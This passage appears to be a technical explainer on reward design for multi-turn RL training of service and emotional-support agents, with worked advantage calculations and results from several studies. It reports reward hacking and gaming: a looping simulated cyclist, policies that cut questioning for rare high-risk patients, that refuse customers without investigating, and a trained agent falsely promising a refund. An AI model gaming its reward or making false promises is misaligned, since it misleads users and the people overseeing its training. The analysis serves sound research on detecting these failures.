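The penalty starts at zero. After each training step, a PID controller, the kind of mechanism that holds a car at a set speed, adjusts it:

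new penalty = old penalty + a × excess + b × accumulated excess + c × latest change in excess

The excess is the share of conversations in which the policy issued a voucher, minus a target, which is 30% in the main experiments. The program keeps the penalty between 0 and 5. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.07 and c is zero, and the voucher rate falls steadily from 70%.

| Voucher rate | Excess | Accumulated excess | Penalty after the update |
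|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

The penalty is still rising when the policy reaches the target because the accumulated excess remains. If the rate then dropped to 20% and stayed there, the penalty would rise for seven more updates before falling. The published formula therefore tends to push the rate below the target for a while, after which the policy can start issuing vouchers again.

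Gao and colleagues show something like this in two training runs, where the voucher rate started high, fell as the penalty took effect, and then slowly rose again. With a target of 30%, one spike in the penalty was enough, and the rate settled at about 28%. With a target of 20%, the rising rate reached the limit and triggered a second large spike in the penalty between steps 60 and 80, before settling at about 20%.

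The penalty is the same whether or not the customer deserves the voucher, so only the judge's marks distinguish the two cases. The target is also a quota, set without regard to how many complaints are justified. If 40% of customers were owed a voucher, a policy that gave vouchers to exactly 30% would have to refuse at least a quarter of those who were owed one.

### Seven replies to an angry customer

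Gao and colleagues publish one conversation in which a hostile customer asks a deliberately weak agent where her order is, along with the judge's marks for every reply. The calculation below uses their marks and assumes that the customer's final satisfaction counts as 0.4, that the voucher penalty is 0.5, and that the turns in the pool have a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| What the reply did | Persona | Stage | General | Rules | Weighted marks | Reward | Advantage |
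|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sympathised, asked nothing | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.625 | 1.025 | −0.35 |
| 2. Promised an update once the order left the restaurant | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.15 | −0.10 |
| 3. Refused a refund "unless there is a significant problem" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.15 | −0.10 |
| 4. Gave her a $10 coupon | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.15 | −2.10 |
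| 5. Apologised and refused a refund again | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.40 |
| 6. Promised to escalate the complaint | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.875 | 1.275 | +0.15 |
| 7. Promised the refund | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.4 | −1.60 |

The coupon reply has the lowest reward, 0.15 (0.4 + 0.25 − 0.5). This is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, and the penalty accounts for 1.0 of those standard deviations. The outcome score shifts the advantages of all seven turns equally. If the customer had left with a satisfaction of 0.8 and the pool had stayed the same, every advantage would be 0.8 higher, and five of the seven would be positive instead of two.

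The weighted marks are calculated on the assumption that all four principles count equally. If the weight missing from the published settings belonged to the stage principle, the third reply would get full marks, even though the judge wrote that the reply skipped the information-gathering stage.

Some of the marks seem inconsistent with the rubric. The second reply promises to update the customer later, but the policy is instructed not to say that anyone will contact her, because it can only answer in the current chat. An impossible promise should get 0% for general quality, but the judge gave this reply 100%. With the correct mark, the reply's advantage would be −0.60 instead of −0.10. The judge was able to apply the rule, since it caught the false promise in the last reply.

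The fifth reply is more worrying because it receives the largest push upwards. The judge took marks off the first three replies for not asking about the order. By the fifth, the agent still hasn't asked, yet the judge awards full marks for stage and praises a firm refusal of "unreasonable demands". Whether her demand is unreasonable depends on what happened to the order, which nobody has checked. Over many conversations, such marks would teach the policy to refuse hostile customers without investigating.

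### What adding the scores first can hide

The program adds the three parts before it normalises them, so whichever part varies most dominates the comparison. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates the problem with two groups, each with two attempts and two possible rewards. The first attempt earns nothing in either group, while the second earns one reward in the first group and both in the second. Normalising the totals gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, so the better result gets no extra credit. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately and then adds them, which gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the one used elsewhere here.

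The voucher penalty is the part of Meituan's reward most likely to dominate, because it can reach 5 while the judge's marks never total more than 1. If one turn in twenty issued a voucher and the penalty were at its maximum, the standard deviation in the example would rise from 0.5 to about 1.2, and full marks on one principle would be worth only about 0.2 in advantage, down from 0.5. The policy would learn little about tone or procedure until the penalty fell. Normalising each part separately would prevent this, but it would also remove any constant multiplier, including the size of the penalty, so the developer would have to multiply by the penalty afterwards.

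### Credit for what a reply makes possible

Meituan's formula gives a turn no credit for later turns except through the outcome score, which all turns share. If a good question in the second turn leads to an excellent solution in the fourth, only the fourth turn gets the marks for the solution. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* did pass credit for later steps back to earlier ones.

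*MICA* does so for emotional support. Its reward for a reply is the fall in the person's distance from the origin, the point at which every need is met. Suppose the distance is 10 at the start and 8, 9 and 4 after three replies. The rewards are 2, −1 and 5. Each reply's *return* then adds the later rewards, multiplied by 0.95 for every turn of delay:

- Third reply: 5
- Second reply: −1 + 0.95 × 5 = 3.75
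- First reply: 2 + 0.95 × (−1) + 0.95² × 5 ≈ 5.56

The second reply left the person worse off, perhaps because it raised something painful, but its return is well above zero because a large improvement followed. We can't tell from one conversation whether the painful question made the improvement possible or the third reply succeeded despite it. As with any outcome reward, training has to average over many conversations to distinguish these cases, though each return here covers a shorter stretch of dialogue.

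Rewarding the person's closeness to the origin after each reply would be simpler, but that closeness mostly reflects earlier turns, so a poor reply to someone who already feels better would outscore a good reply to someone in despair. *MICA* tested both this reward and the fall in distance with an 8-billion-parameter policy, comparing each turn with all the others in its group. Training on distance raised the *EMPA* benchmark score from 13.3 to 18.2, and training on the fall in distance raised it to 38.5.

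*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (November 2026) looks ahead by simulation instead. For each reply, it restores the simulated user to their state of mind at that point, continues the conversation for a fixed number of turns, and measures the improvement. It then weights emotional and cognitive progress according to what the user currently prefers. This limits the credit for each reply to what happens within those turns, but it takes more computation. Looking three turns ahead from each of eight replies would add as many as 24 exchanges to one conversation.

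### Why upsetting someone and comforting them again doesn't pay

Without the discount, the rewards for falls in distance add up to the total improvement:

(10 − 8) + (8 − 9) + (9 − 4) = 10 − 4 = 6

Each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the program rewarded improvements and ignored setbacks, the same conversation would receive a reward of 7, and a policy could keep increasing its reward by making the person feel worse and then better.

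Reinforcement learning has a history of such mistakes. In one well-known experiment, a simulated cyclist received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several of these bugs to the form of the extra reward, and showed that one form is safe:

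extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount, and Φ, the *potential*, is any function that gives each state a value, such as one based on distance from the goal. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the distances do above. If every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the policy does, so they give the policy earlier feedback without changing which policy is best.

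*MICA*'s reward has this form if the potential is minus the distance and γ is 1. But the guarantee concerns extra rewards added to a task that already has its own, and here the fall in distance is the whole reward. Conversations also end at different distances, and the training aims to reduce the final distance. The mathematics explains why detours earn no extra reward, but whether the distance measures what the person needs still depends on the judge.

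The discount also weakens the cancellation, because *MICA* discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn but doesn't apply the discount inside the reward itself. Suppose the first reply reduces the distance from 10 to 4, and it stays there until the fifteenth reply lets it return to 10. The first reply's return is 6 − 0.95¹⁴ × 6, or about 3.1, although the person has ended up where they began. *MICA* can therefore overrate quick comfort that wears off. Putting the discount inside the reward also has a drawback, because a reply that left the person's distance unchanged at 10 would earn 10 − 0.95 × 10 = 0.5.

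### Two comparisons for every turn

*MICA* turns these numbers into advantages by making two comparisons within each group of four conversations that start from the same scenario:

same-turn advantage = (return − mean return at that turn number) ÷ standard deviation at that turn number

whole-group advantage = (reward − mean reward of all turns in the group) ÷ their standard deviation

The final advantage is the average of the two. Returns need the narrower comparison because an early turn has more of the conversation ahead of it than a late one, and the average return in the training data did shift with turn number. Immediate rewards showed no such trend, so the program can pool them.

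Suppose the distances in the other three conversations of the group are 10, 9, 8, 7; then 10, 8, 7, 7; then 10, 11, 11, 10. The conversation above gets these advantages:

| Reply | Distance | Reward | Return | Same-turn advantage | Whole-group advantage | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 8 | 2 | 5.56 | +1.37 | +0.65 | +1.01 |
| Second | 8 → 9 | −1 | 3.75 | +1.62 | −1.31 | +0.16 |
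| Third | 9 → 4 | 5 | 5 | +1.69 | +2.62 | +2.16 |

The second reply scores badly for its immediate effect but well for what followed, so training makes it slightly more likely. Training on the immediate reward alone would make it less likely.

The same-turn comparison is rough because the four second replies answer different messages from people in different states, and someone the policy has already upset has more room to recover. Late in a conversation, there may also be too few replies to compare. If only two of the four conversations reach the twelfth turn, their same-turn advantages are +1 and −1 whether the returns differ by 0.1 or by 10. If only one reaches it, its same-turn advantage is zero.

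The same marks from the judge can also produce different rewards, depending on the person's current needs. If someone's three needs are all 6, a reply that reduces each by 1 earns 1.73. If the needs are 8, 1 and 1, the same reductions earn 1.12. In the published twelve-turn conversation, the judge gave identical marks on eleven turns, so most of the difference between rewards must have come from the person's needs at each turn rather than the quality of the replies.

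Combining the two comparisons helped in tests. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 58.2 on *EMPA* with the mixture, 54.5 with the same-turn comparison alone and 50.8 with the whole-group comparison alone, which also produced occasional very large updates. In a separate test with five trials per setting, the mixture had little effect on how many of *EMPA*'s 30 cases the policy passed. The average was 8.0 with only the whole-group comparison, 9.0 with equal weights and 8.4 with only the same-turn comparison. But the standard deviation between trials fell from 2.55 to 0.71 with equal weights, so the clearest benefit there was steadier training.

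### Moving credit between turns without changing the total

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, take their turn scores from the user simulator. Their 2,222 scenarios cover comforting someone after a loss, refusing a demand under pressure, making up for one's own mistake, and getting to know a stranger. After each reply, the simulator writes a brief explanation and updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust and engage with the policy. The turn score is

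turn score = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

The outcome score rates the final state on a scale where the starting state is 0, a realistic success for that scenario is +1 and a clear failure is −1. If the policy refuses a user a refund, the conversation can count as a success even if the user is unhappy about it.

The obvious next step is to add a multiple of the turn score to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Zhu and colleagues found that this distorts the comparison between conversations, so they first subtract the conversation's own average:

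advantage = outcome advantage + 15 × (turn score − average turn score in the conversation)

Suppose a conversation has an outcome advantage of +0.5 and turn scores of 0.10, −0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, which average 0.03. Subtracting that average from each score, multiplying by 15 and adding the outcome advantage gives turn advantages of +1.55, −0.70, +0.65 and +0.50. These still average +0.5, so the centred scores only shift credit between turns. Without centring, the advantages would be +2.00, −0.25, +1.10 and +0.95, which average +0.95.

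The extra 0.45 counts the user's improvement a second time, since the outcome score already includes it. This bonus also depends on length, because the same total improvement gives a four-turn conversation twice the bonus of an eight-turn one. Since the bonus is not relative to the other attempts, even a worse-than-average conversation gets a push upwards if the user improved at all. The uncentred version's training curve fits this explanation, since it rose at first and then began to decline soon after the average reward became positive.

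GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so four conversations with nearly identical scores can produce large advantages. Scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.41 have a standard deviation of 0.005, which turns a difference of 0.01 into advantages of −1 and +1. Zhu and colleagues also set a minimum divisor of 0.1, which shrinks these advantages to −0.05 and +0.05.

After training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was tested on 213 new scenarios. The scores are on a scale from −100 to +100.

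| Version | All scenarios | Refusing under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −22.4 | −21.4 |
| Outcome score only | −4.9 | −16.0 |
| Turn scores without centring | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| Centred turn scores, no minimum spread | +14.4 | −11.1 |
| Full method | +22.4 | +0.2 |

This is direct evidence that turn-level credit helps, because the outcome-only version had the same scenarios, simulator and starting model. The researchers give one figure per version with no spread across repeated runs, so the smaller gaps are less certain than the gap between −4.9 and +22.4. The score also rose from −23.7 to +16.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a simulator not used in training. Human annotators compared 15 models on the same scenarios, and their ranking broadly matched the simulators', but the trained models were not among the 15.

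In one published example, a customer asks for a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14. The untrained model repeats the rule, while the trained one asks what went wrong, learns that a feature is missing, and offers to log a request for it and apply a credit for the wasted time. The simulated customer ends up much calmer. Zhu and colleagues regard the credit as within policy, but nothing in the reward would have penalized the model for giving more than it should.

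### Matching the formula to the conversation

Centring works for Zhu and colleagues because their turn scores and their outcome score measure the same thing. Meituan's judge measures procedure, which customer satisfaction leaves out, and centring its marks would discard some of that information. In conversation A, where the policy refunded £24 for a £3 drink, each turn had an outcome advantage of +1.4. Suppose a judge gave the four turns 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1. Centred marks with a weight of 2 would leave the refund at +0.4 and raise the last two turns to +1.9. A larger weight would push the refund below zero but raise the last two turns by the same total amount. If every reply broke the rules equally, centred marks would not penalise the conversation at all. Meituan's uncentred marks can lower a conversation's total advantage, so they suit a company that doesn't trust its satisfaction scores.

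Delayed credit matters less in customer service than in emotional support, because the SOP specifies in advance which questions are needed. A judge can reward "What was wrong with the order?" as soon as the policy asks it. Nobody can specify in advance which painful question will help a grieving person, so emotional support has more to gain from *MICA*'s returns. These returns require an environment that tracks the person's needs after every reply, and *MICA* names this dependence as its main limitation. Zhu and colleagues' method needs similar tracking, though its simulator already supplies the scores. The method gives no turn-specific credit for later effects. With distances of 10, 8, 9 and 4, centring would give the second of the three replies the lowest credit.

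The voucher penalty doesn't depend on the rest of Meituan's formula, so a developer could add it to either of the other methods. No study has compared all three on the same task. A developer who has human labels for a few hundred turns can compare them before training by calculating the advantages under each formula and counting how many of the turns that people marked as bad get a positive advantage.

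## What turn-by-turn scores add to training

Calculating advantages before training shows which replies a formula would encourage, but not what kind of policy the training produces. Turn scores can improve a policy in two ways. They can measure something the final score leaves out, such as whether the agent asked what was wrong before paying. They can also credit a good result to the replies that produced it. Most experiments change both, but Murphy and Saenz changed only what the reward measures, and one comparison in *MICA* changes only which replies get the credit.

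### Rewarding a policy for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz used exact rules in place of a judge, so errors in judging can't explain their results. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on three simulated tasks:

- Refill triage: whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The policy can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, and choose among five actions.
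- Diagnostics: what to do about chest or abdominal symptoms, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment, with 18 findings and five actions.
- Dosing: how intensively to treat a patient with an anticoagulant, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding, with six findings and three actions.

At each turn, the policy either asks about one finding, which the simulator reports as present or absent, or commits to an action. Both moves are structured commands, so the study can't measure empathy. The reward is the value of the action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question asked. An action worth 0.90 therefore earns 0.81 after three questions.

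Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities themselves, so they could calculate the best possible strategy. That strategy is to always ask the most useful question and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. In diagnostics, this takes 3.9 questions on average.

The outcome-only version of GRPO trains on this reward alone. Another version adds credit for information:

training reward = value of action − 0.03 × questions + λ × (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

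Uncertainty means entropy, which is zero when only one condition is possible and highest when all conditions are equally likely. The weight λ scales the credit for information. Murphy and Saenz calculate this credit for each question but add it up over the whole attempt, so the intermediate values cancel, as the distances in *MICA* do. The credit changes what the reward contains, but every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage. All the tests use the original reward, without the credit.

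For diagnostics, they trained each version three times. The table gives averages with the standard deviation between training runs.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | With credit for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
| Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
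| Average reward on high-risk cases | 0.160 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 0.157 ± 0.057 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward while the policy asked fewer questions. For one high-risk patient with abdominal symptoms, the policy most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. The best strategy, which earns 0.83, is to ask four questions and then start emergency treatment. Such patients are rare, so the policy loses little average reward by mishandling them, and it avoids the penalty for asking everyone else more questions.

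Credit for information helped most with the moderate-risk patients, who made up 35 of the 60 test cases. An attempt counts as near-optimal if its reward is within 0.03 of the best strategy's. The policy had 12 attempts at each case, so the 67% reflects what it can do rather than what it usually does. The average reward rose by only 0.028, slightly less than the penalty for asking one question, and the ranges of the training runs overlap. The best strategy beats the best fixed action by 0.161, so the gain is about a sixth of what asking questions can add.

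The extra credit did not restore careful questioning. The policy still asked about half as many questions as the best strategy, and it asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average. The test set had only two high-risk patients. The untrained model and every run with the extra credit made a near-optimal attempt on one of them, while one of the three outcome-only runs did so on neither. This evidence is too limited to show whether the extra credit makes the policy safer in emergencies.

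Murphy and Saenz also tried a version that separates asking from deciding. In one phase the policy may only ask questions, and training rewards it for gathering enough evidence to identify the condition. In the other it may only choose an action, using what it has found out. At its best checkpoint, this version reached a near-optimal attempt on both high-risk patients with 4.4 questions per case, but the researchers chose that checkpoint using the test cases. By the end of training, it again managed this for only one of the two patients and was asking 5.0 questions per case. At the best checkpoint, near-optimal attempts on low-risk patients had fallen from 48% to 4%, because the policy kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

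### When a question earns more than it costs

The dosing task shows how sensitive the result is to λ. A useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so it receives a reward of 0.33 × λ and a penalty of 0.03.

| λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions per case | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
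| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks about 2.8 questions. With λ at 0.03, the credit for a question is smaller than the penalty for asking it, so the policy asks as few questions as it does without any credit. With λ at 0.2, the credit is more than twice the penalty even if the answer would not change the dose, so the policy keeps asking. In diagnostics, the policy asked too few questions with λ at 0.2.

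With a credit of 0.1, the average number of questions was close to ideal, but the policy asked a single question in 62% of attempts. This implies that it asked about 5.4 in the others, when there are only six findings to ask about. Its reward was also lower than with no credit. Murphy and Saenz point out that this task offers little to gain, since even the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075. They trained each setting once, so the small differences in reward mean little, but the change in the number of questions is large.

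In refill triage, the extra credit did not preserve good habits the model already had. Fine-tuning on example conversations had taught it to ask 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning then cut that to 1.3 with the outcome-only reward and 1.6 with the extra credit. The overall reward rose in both versions, but the reward on the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032 with the outcome-only reward and 0.043 with the extra credit. The extra credit only delayed the decline. At an early checkpoint, the version with extra credit still scored 0.205 on high-risk patients, while the outcome-only version had already fallen to −0.007.

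A reward cannot reinforce an action that the policy never tries. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the fine-tuning examples for diagnostics, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so reinforcement learning would have had no examples of that choice to reward.

A developer who trains with a judge must strike the same balance. Meituan's rule against stalling works like the question cost here, and its marks for well-aimed questions work like λ. The clinical results suggest counting the policy's questions during training, separately for easy and difficult cases, because the total reward can rise while the questioning gets worse.

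### Empathy in a clinical interview

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients in ordinary language. During training, a language model scored every reply on eight qualities: safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, completeness, information gathering, agreement with an expert standard for the case, empathy and clarity, and humility. The empathy score rewards simple and reassuring language. The humility score penalises unwarranted certainty, which should discourage reassurance that the evidence doesn't support.

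The reward for a turn is normally a weighted sum of the eight marks, but serious faults override it:

- If the safety mark is below a threshold, the reward is −1.
- If safety is acceptable but reasoning or accuracy is below the threshold, the reward is −0.75.

Suppose all eight marks run from 0 to 1 and count equally. A reply that clearly and kindly tells a patient with a heart attack to rest might get 0 for safety and 1 for each of the other seven. A plain average would give it 0.875, but the override gives it −1. Meituan's formula has no override, so a reply can make up for a broken business rule with good marks elsewhere. The final diagnosis earns a separate reward of 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

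On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, Doctor-R1 scored 47.2 for communication, compared with 22.1 for Baichuan-M2, another medical model. Its overall score was 36.3, compared with 26.4 for UltraMedical-70B, a model almost nine times its size. These comparisons don't show how much the empathy mark contributed, because the models differ in much more than their rewards. Before each reply, Doctor-R1 also looks up similar situations in a store of earlier exchanges that scored well and adds them to its prompt.

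### What Meituan's judge contributed

Gao and colleagues came closer to measuring what a generative judge adds by removing parts of their own reward one at a time. They tested each policy three times on 80 customers simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, a different simulator from the one used in training. Another prompted model scored each conversation out of 28 for communication and out of 12 for logic, which included following the SOP.

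These are the results for the policy with 7 billion parameters and the more difficult mix of customers:

| Version | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Logic (out of 12) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.13 | 6.87 | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned on about 2,000 good conversations | 2.00 | 9.64 | 41.7% |
| Trained on the judge's marks alone | 2.42 | 10.21 | 41.2% |
| Full method | 2.74 | 10.07 | 30.8% |

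Without the judge, the logic score fell from 10.07 to 9.56, which was also the score for ordinary GRPO. The untrained model scored 6.87, so most of the improvement in logic didn't depend on the judge.

The difference of 0.51 is about 4% of the scale. The full method's logic score had a standard deviation of 0.25 between test runs. If the version without the judge varied as much, the difference is about two and a half standard errors, which is probably more than chance variation in the tests. But repeated tests of one trained policy don't show how much the result would vary between training runs, and Gao and colleagues don't report repeating the training.

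This second kind of variation may matter. When Gao and colleagues removed the voucher penalty, the policy gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations. Satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.60, even though the vouchers should have pleased customers. Restraint may make for better conversations, or the 0.14 difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. Ordinary GRPO reached 2.67, so it isn't clear that the judge made customers happier.

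Training on the judge's marks alone gave the highest logic score, only 0.14 above the full method's. Satisfaction was 0.32 lower than with the full method, and the voucher rate was well above the 30% target. This makes sense because the judge penalises vouchers offered too early but gives full marks to those that follow a proper investigation, and the four principles don't limit how many customers receive one. The marks also measure whether each reply was appropriate, not whether the customer's problem was solved. They therefore can't replace the outcome score or the voucher penalty.

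### Marks for what the training rewarded

The test rubric for logic overlaps heavily with the criteria that the judge applied during training. At least seven of its 12 points concern behaviour that both reward:

- asking useful questions and avoiding redundant ones (2 points)
- adapting to how cooperative the customer is (2 points)
- following the order of the SOP (1 point)
- making no false promises (1 point)
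- giving no compensation without evidence (1 point)

A higher logic score therefore shows that the policy learned what the judge rewarded. That is a real result, since the training could have failed, but it doesn't show that the service improved in ways the judge didn't score.

The test scores also contain errors large enough to matter. In one conversation that Gao and colleagues publish as an example of adherence to the SOP, an uncooperative customer refuses to send a photo and demands her money back. The trained policy ends with the promise, "I will initiate the refund process immediately." It cannot issue refunds, and under the test rubric any reply that promises one scores 0 for truthfulness. The conversation still received 12 out of 12 for logic, which is one point more than the rubric allows, and that error is about twice the judge's whole measured effect.

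To avoid this overlap, Gao and colleagues used τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, in which the simulated user can also operate tools. The policies had not been trained on any of its three domains. A program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. In the retail and airline tasks, it also checks whether the agent told the user everything necessary.

| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
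|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 15.8% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, full method | 21.1% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
| 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 43.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, full method | 47.4% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

The full method does better in all six comparisons, but the gains are small in absolute terms. Every airline figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests there were 50 tasks, so the largest gain, eight percentage points, would be four more tasks. The program also counts how many expected actions the agent carried out, which is closer to a check of procedure. This count rose from 169 to 233 for the smaller policy in retail, but only from 74 to 75 for the larger policy in airline tasks.

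A judge that shares the training criteria cannot explain these gains. But on this benchmark, Gao and colleagues compared the full method only with the untrained and fine-tuned models, so practice in live conversations may have been enough to produce the improvement, even without a score for each turn.

### The same marks, credited turn by turn

*MICA* includes a comparison that isolates the effect of credit assignment. Its version of GRPO uses the same judge and turn scores, but adds the scores into one total for the conversation. That total depends only on the person's unmet needs at the start and end, so it works as an outcome reward. All the methods use the same starting models, prompts, simulated users and number of sampled conversations.

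The comparison also covers REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that normalises scores over the whole training batch. One version uses the conversation's total score, and another uses each turn's score. The table shows scores on the *EMPA* benchmark, averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.8.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO, total | REINFORCE++, total | REINFORCE++, each turn | Full method |
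|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The full method beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points, although both used the same kind of information from the judge. The simplest use of separate turn scores, training REINFORCE++ on each turn's own score instead of the sum, added 3 to 19 points. The full method, which also credits a reply for later improvements and compares turns within a group, added another 5 to 8.

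Zhu and colleagues' comparison of outcome-only training with centred turn scores supports the same conclusion. Together, these results are the strongest evidence that turn-level credit helps in emotional support. They don't show whether the judge is right, because turn-level credit will also help a policy learn the judge's mistakes more efficiently.

The size of the gains depends on the test. *EMPA* supplied both the training environment and the benchmark, and both measure progress on the same three dimensions of empathy. The benchmark uses private cases, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaces Qwen3-235B as both judge and simulated user. On EmoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about emotions, the full method beat GRPO by only 1.2 to 3.2 points. The gain may be smaller because multiple-choice questions don't require the long-range planning that the method is meant to improve. Part of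 the larger gain on *EMPA* may also have come from learning *EMPA*'s own criteria.

Giving credit for later effects also made conversations longer. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.9 turns per test conversation when trained only on immediate rewards, and 32.3 when trained only on returns, which include later rewards. *MICA* treats this as desirable, because good support often takes time. The benchmark allows up to 45 turns, far more than most people would spend on a delivery complaint, so a customer-service developer might want to add a penalty for length.

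### New criteria and three test judges

Turn-by-turn criteria can also change what the reward measures from one turn to the next. Huang and colleagues replaced the rewards in two existing training methods for emotional support with CARE's changing rubrics. The methods were the one from *MICA* and RLVER, which originally used a simulated user's emotional reactions as its reward. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B, and three models from different companies judged the results separately.

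The table shows an *EMPA* index that combines the outcome of a conversation with its efficiency and stability, so the numbers aren't comparable with the *EMPA* scores above. The best earlier method in each row is *MICA*'s, which Huang and colleagues reproduced themselves.

| Test judge | Untrained | RLVER | Best earlier method | CARE with RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
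| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

CARE came first under all three judges, ahead of the best earlier method by about 44, 55 and 13 points, but its scores varied widely. DeepSeek's model scored the policy close to perfect, while GPT-5.5 gave it less than 40. The ranking below first place also depended on the judge, because RLVER scored higher than the untrained model under DeepSeek's judge but lower under the other two.

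Some of the highest scores may reflect a preference shared by DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked the replies during CARE's training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the example rubrics used to train the rubric generator, so a DeepSeek test judge could well favour the resulting model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest gain over the earlier method came with Gemini as judge.

When CARE supplied the reward, the choice of training method made little difference. The version built on *MICA*'s method scored within 2.4 points of the one built on RLVER with every judge, while the two original methods had differed by as much as 26 points. One possible reason is that CARE compares only replies to the same message, so it doesn't need to adjust for the person's state after earlier turns.

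CARE's gains on the other benchmarks were smaller but consistent. On SentientBench, where a simulated person's emotions change in response to the policy, 30.3% of CARE's conversations succeeded with GPT-5.5 as the judge, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier method. On EQBench3, which uses role-play and analysis of transcripts, the gain was between 2.6 and 7.7 points. Larger policies gained less. With DeepSeek as the judge, CARE raised the EQBench3 score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 6.6 points. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points, about as much as scores vary between seeds.

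### Which part of the rubric mattered

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with parts of CARE missing and tested them on SentientBench with DeepSeek's judge. The untrained model scored 9.1.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 |
| New criteria each turn, equal weights for the three dimensions | 64.2 |
| Changing weights, six fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| Rubric generator without preference training | 28.2 |
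| Reward model from the best earlier method | 22.9 |

The differences in score are suspiciously large. At face value, they show that the changing weights and the changing criteria are both essential, and that the criteria matter more. But the reward in the last row led to a score of 79.0 on the same test when Huang and colleagues used it with its own training method. Its 22.9 here must therefore reflect a poor match with the rest of the training set-up, and the other incomplete versions may have suffered in the same way.

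The effect of preference training is just as hard to explain by rubric quality alone. On held-out pairs of replies, it modestly raised the share in which the rubric favoured the reply that people preferred, from 47.6% to 59.4%, while the policy's score rose from 28.2 to 91.4. Small differences in reward can add up over the 100 steps of training, but a developer would need to repeat the training runs before relying on a gap this wide.

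CARE also changed how the policies tried to help. The policy trained with RLVER paraphrased less, gave less advice, and offered another way of seeing the situation more often. The training did little harm to other skills. Across four policies, scores on a coding benchmark rose by an average of 5.8 points, math scores stayed about the same, and results on following instructions were mixed.

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds to choose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each one. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and the best earlier method's 23.9%. This supports CARE's first place, but the annotators rated the two earlier methods about equally, whereas all three model judges scored one clearly higher than the other on *EMPA*. The annotators saw single replies and the judges scored whole conversations,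 so both results can be right. The method with the higher *EMPA* scores may also have learned something that raised the judges' scores but that people did not value.

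## How models learn to please the judge, and how to notice

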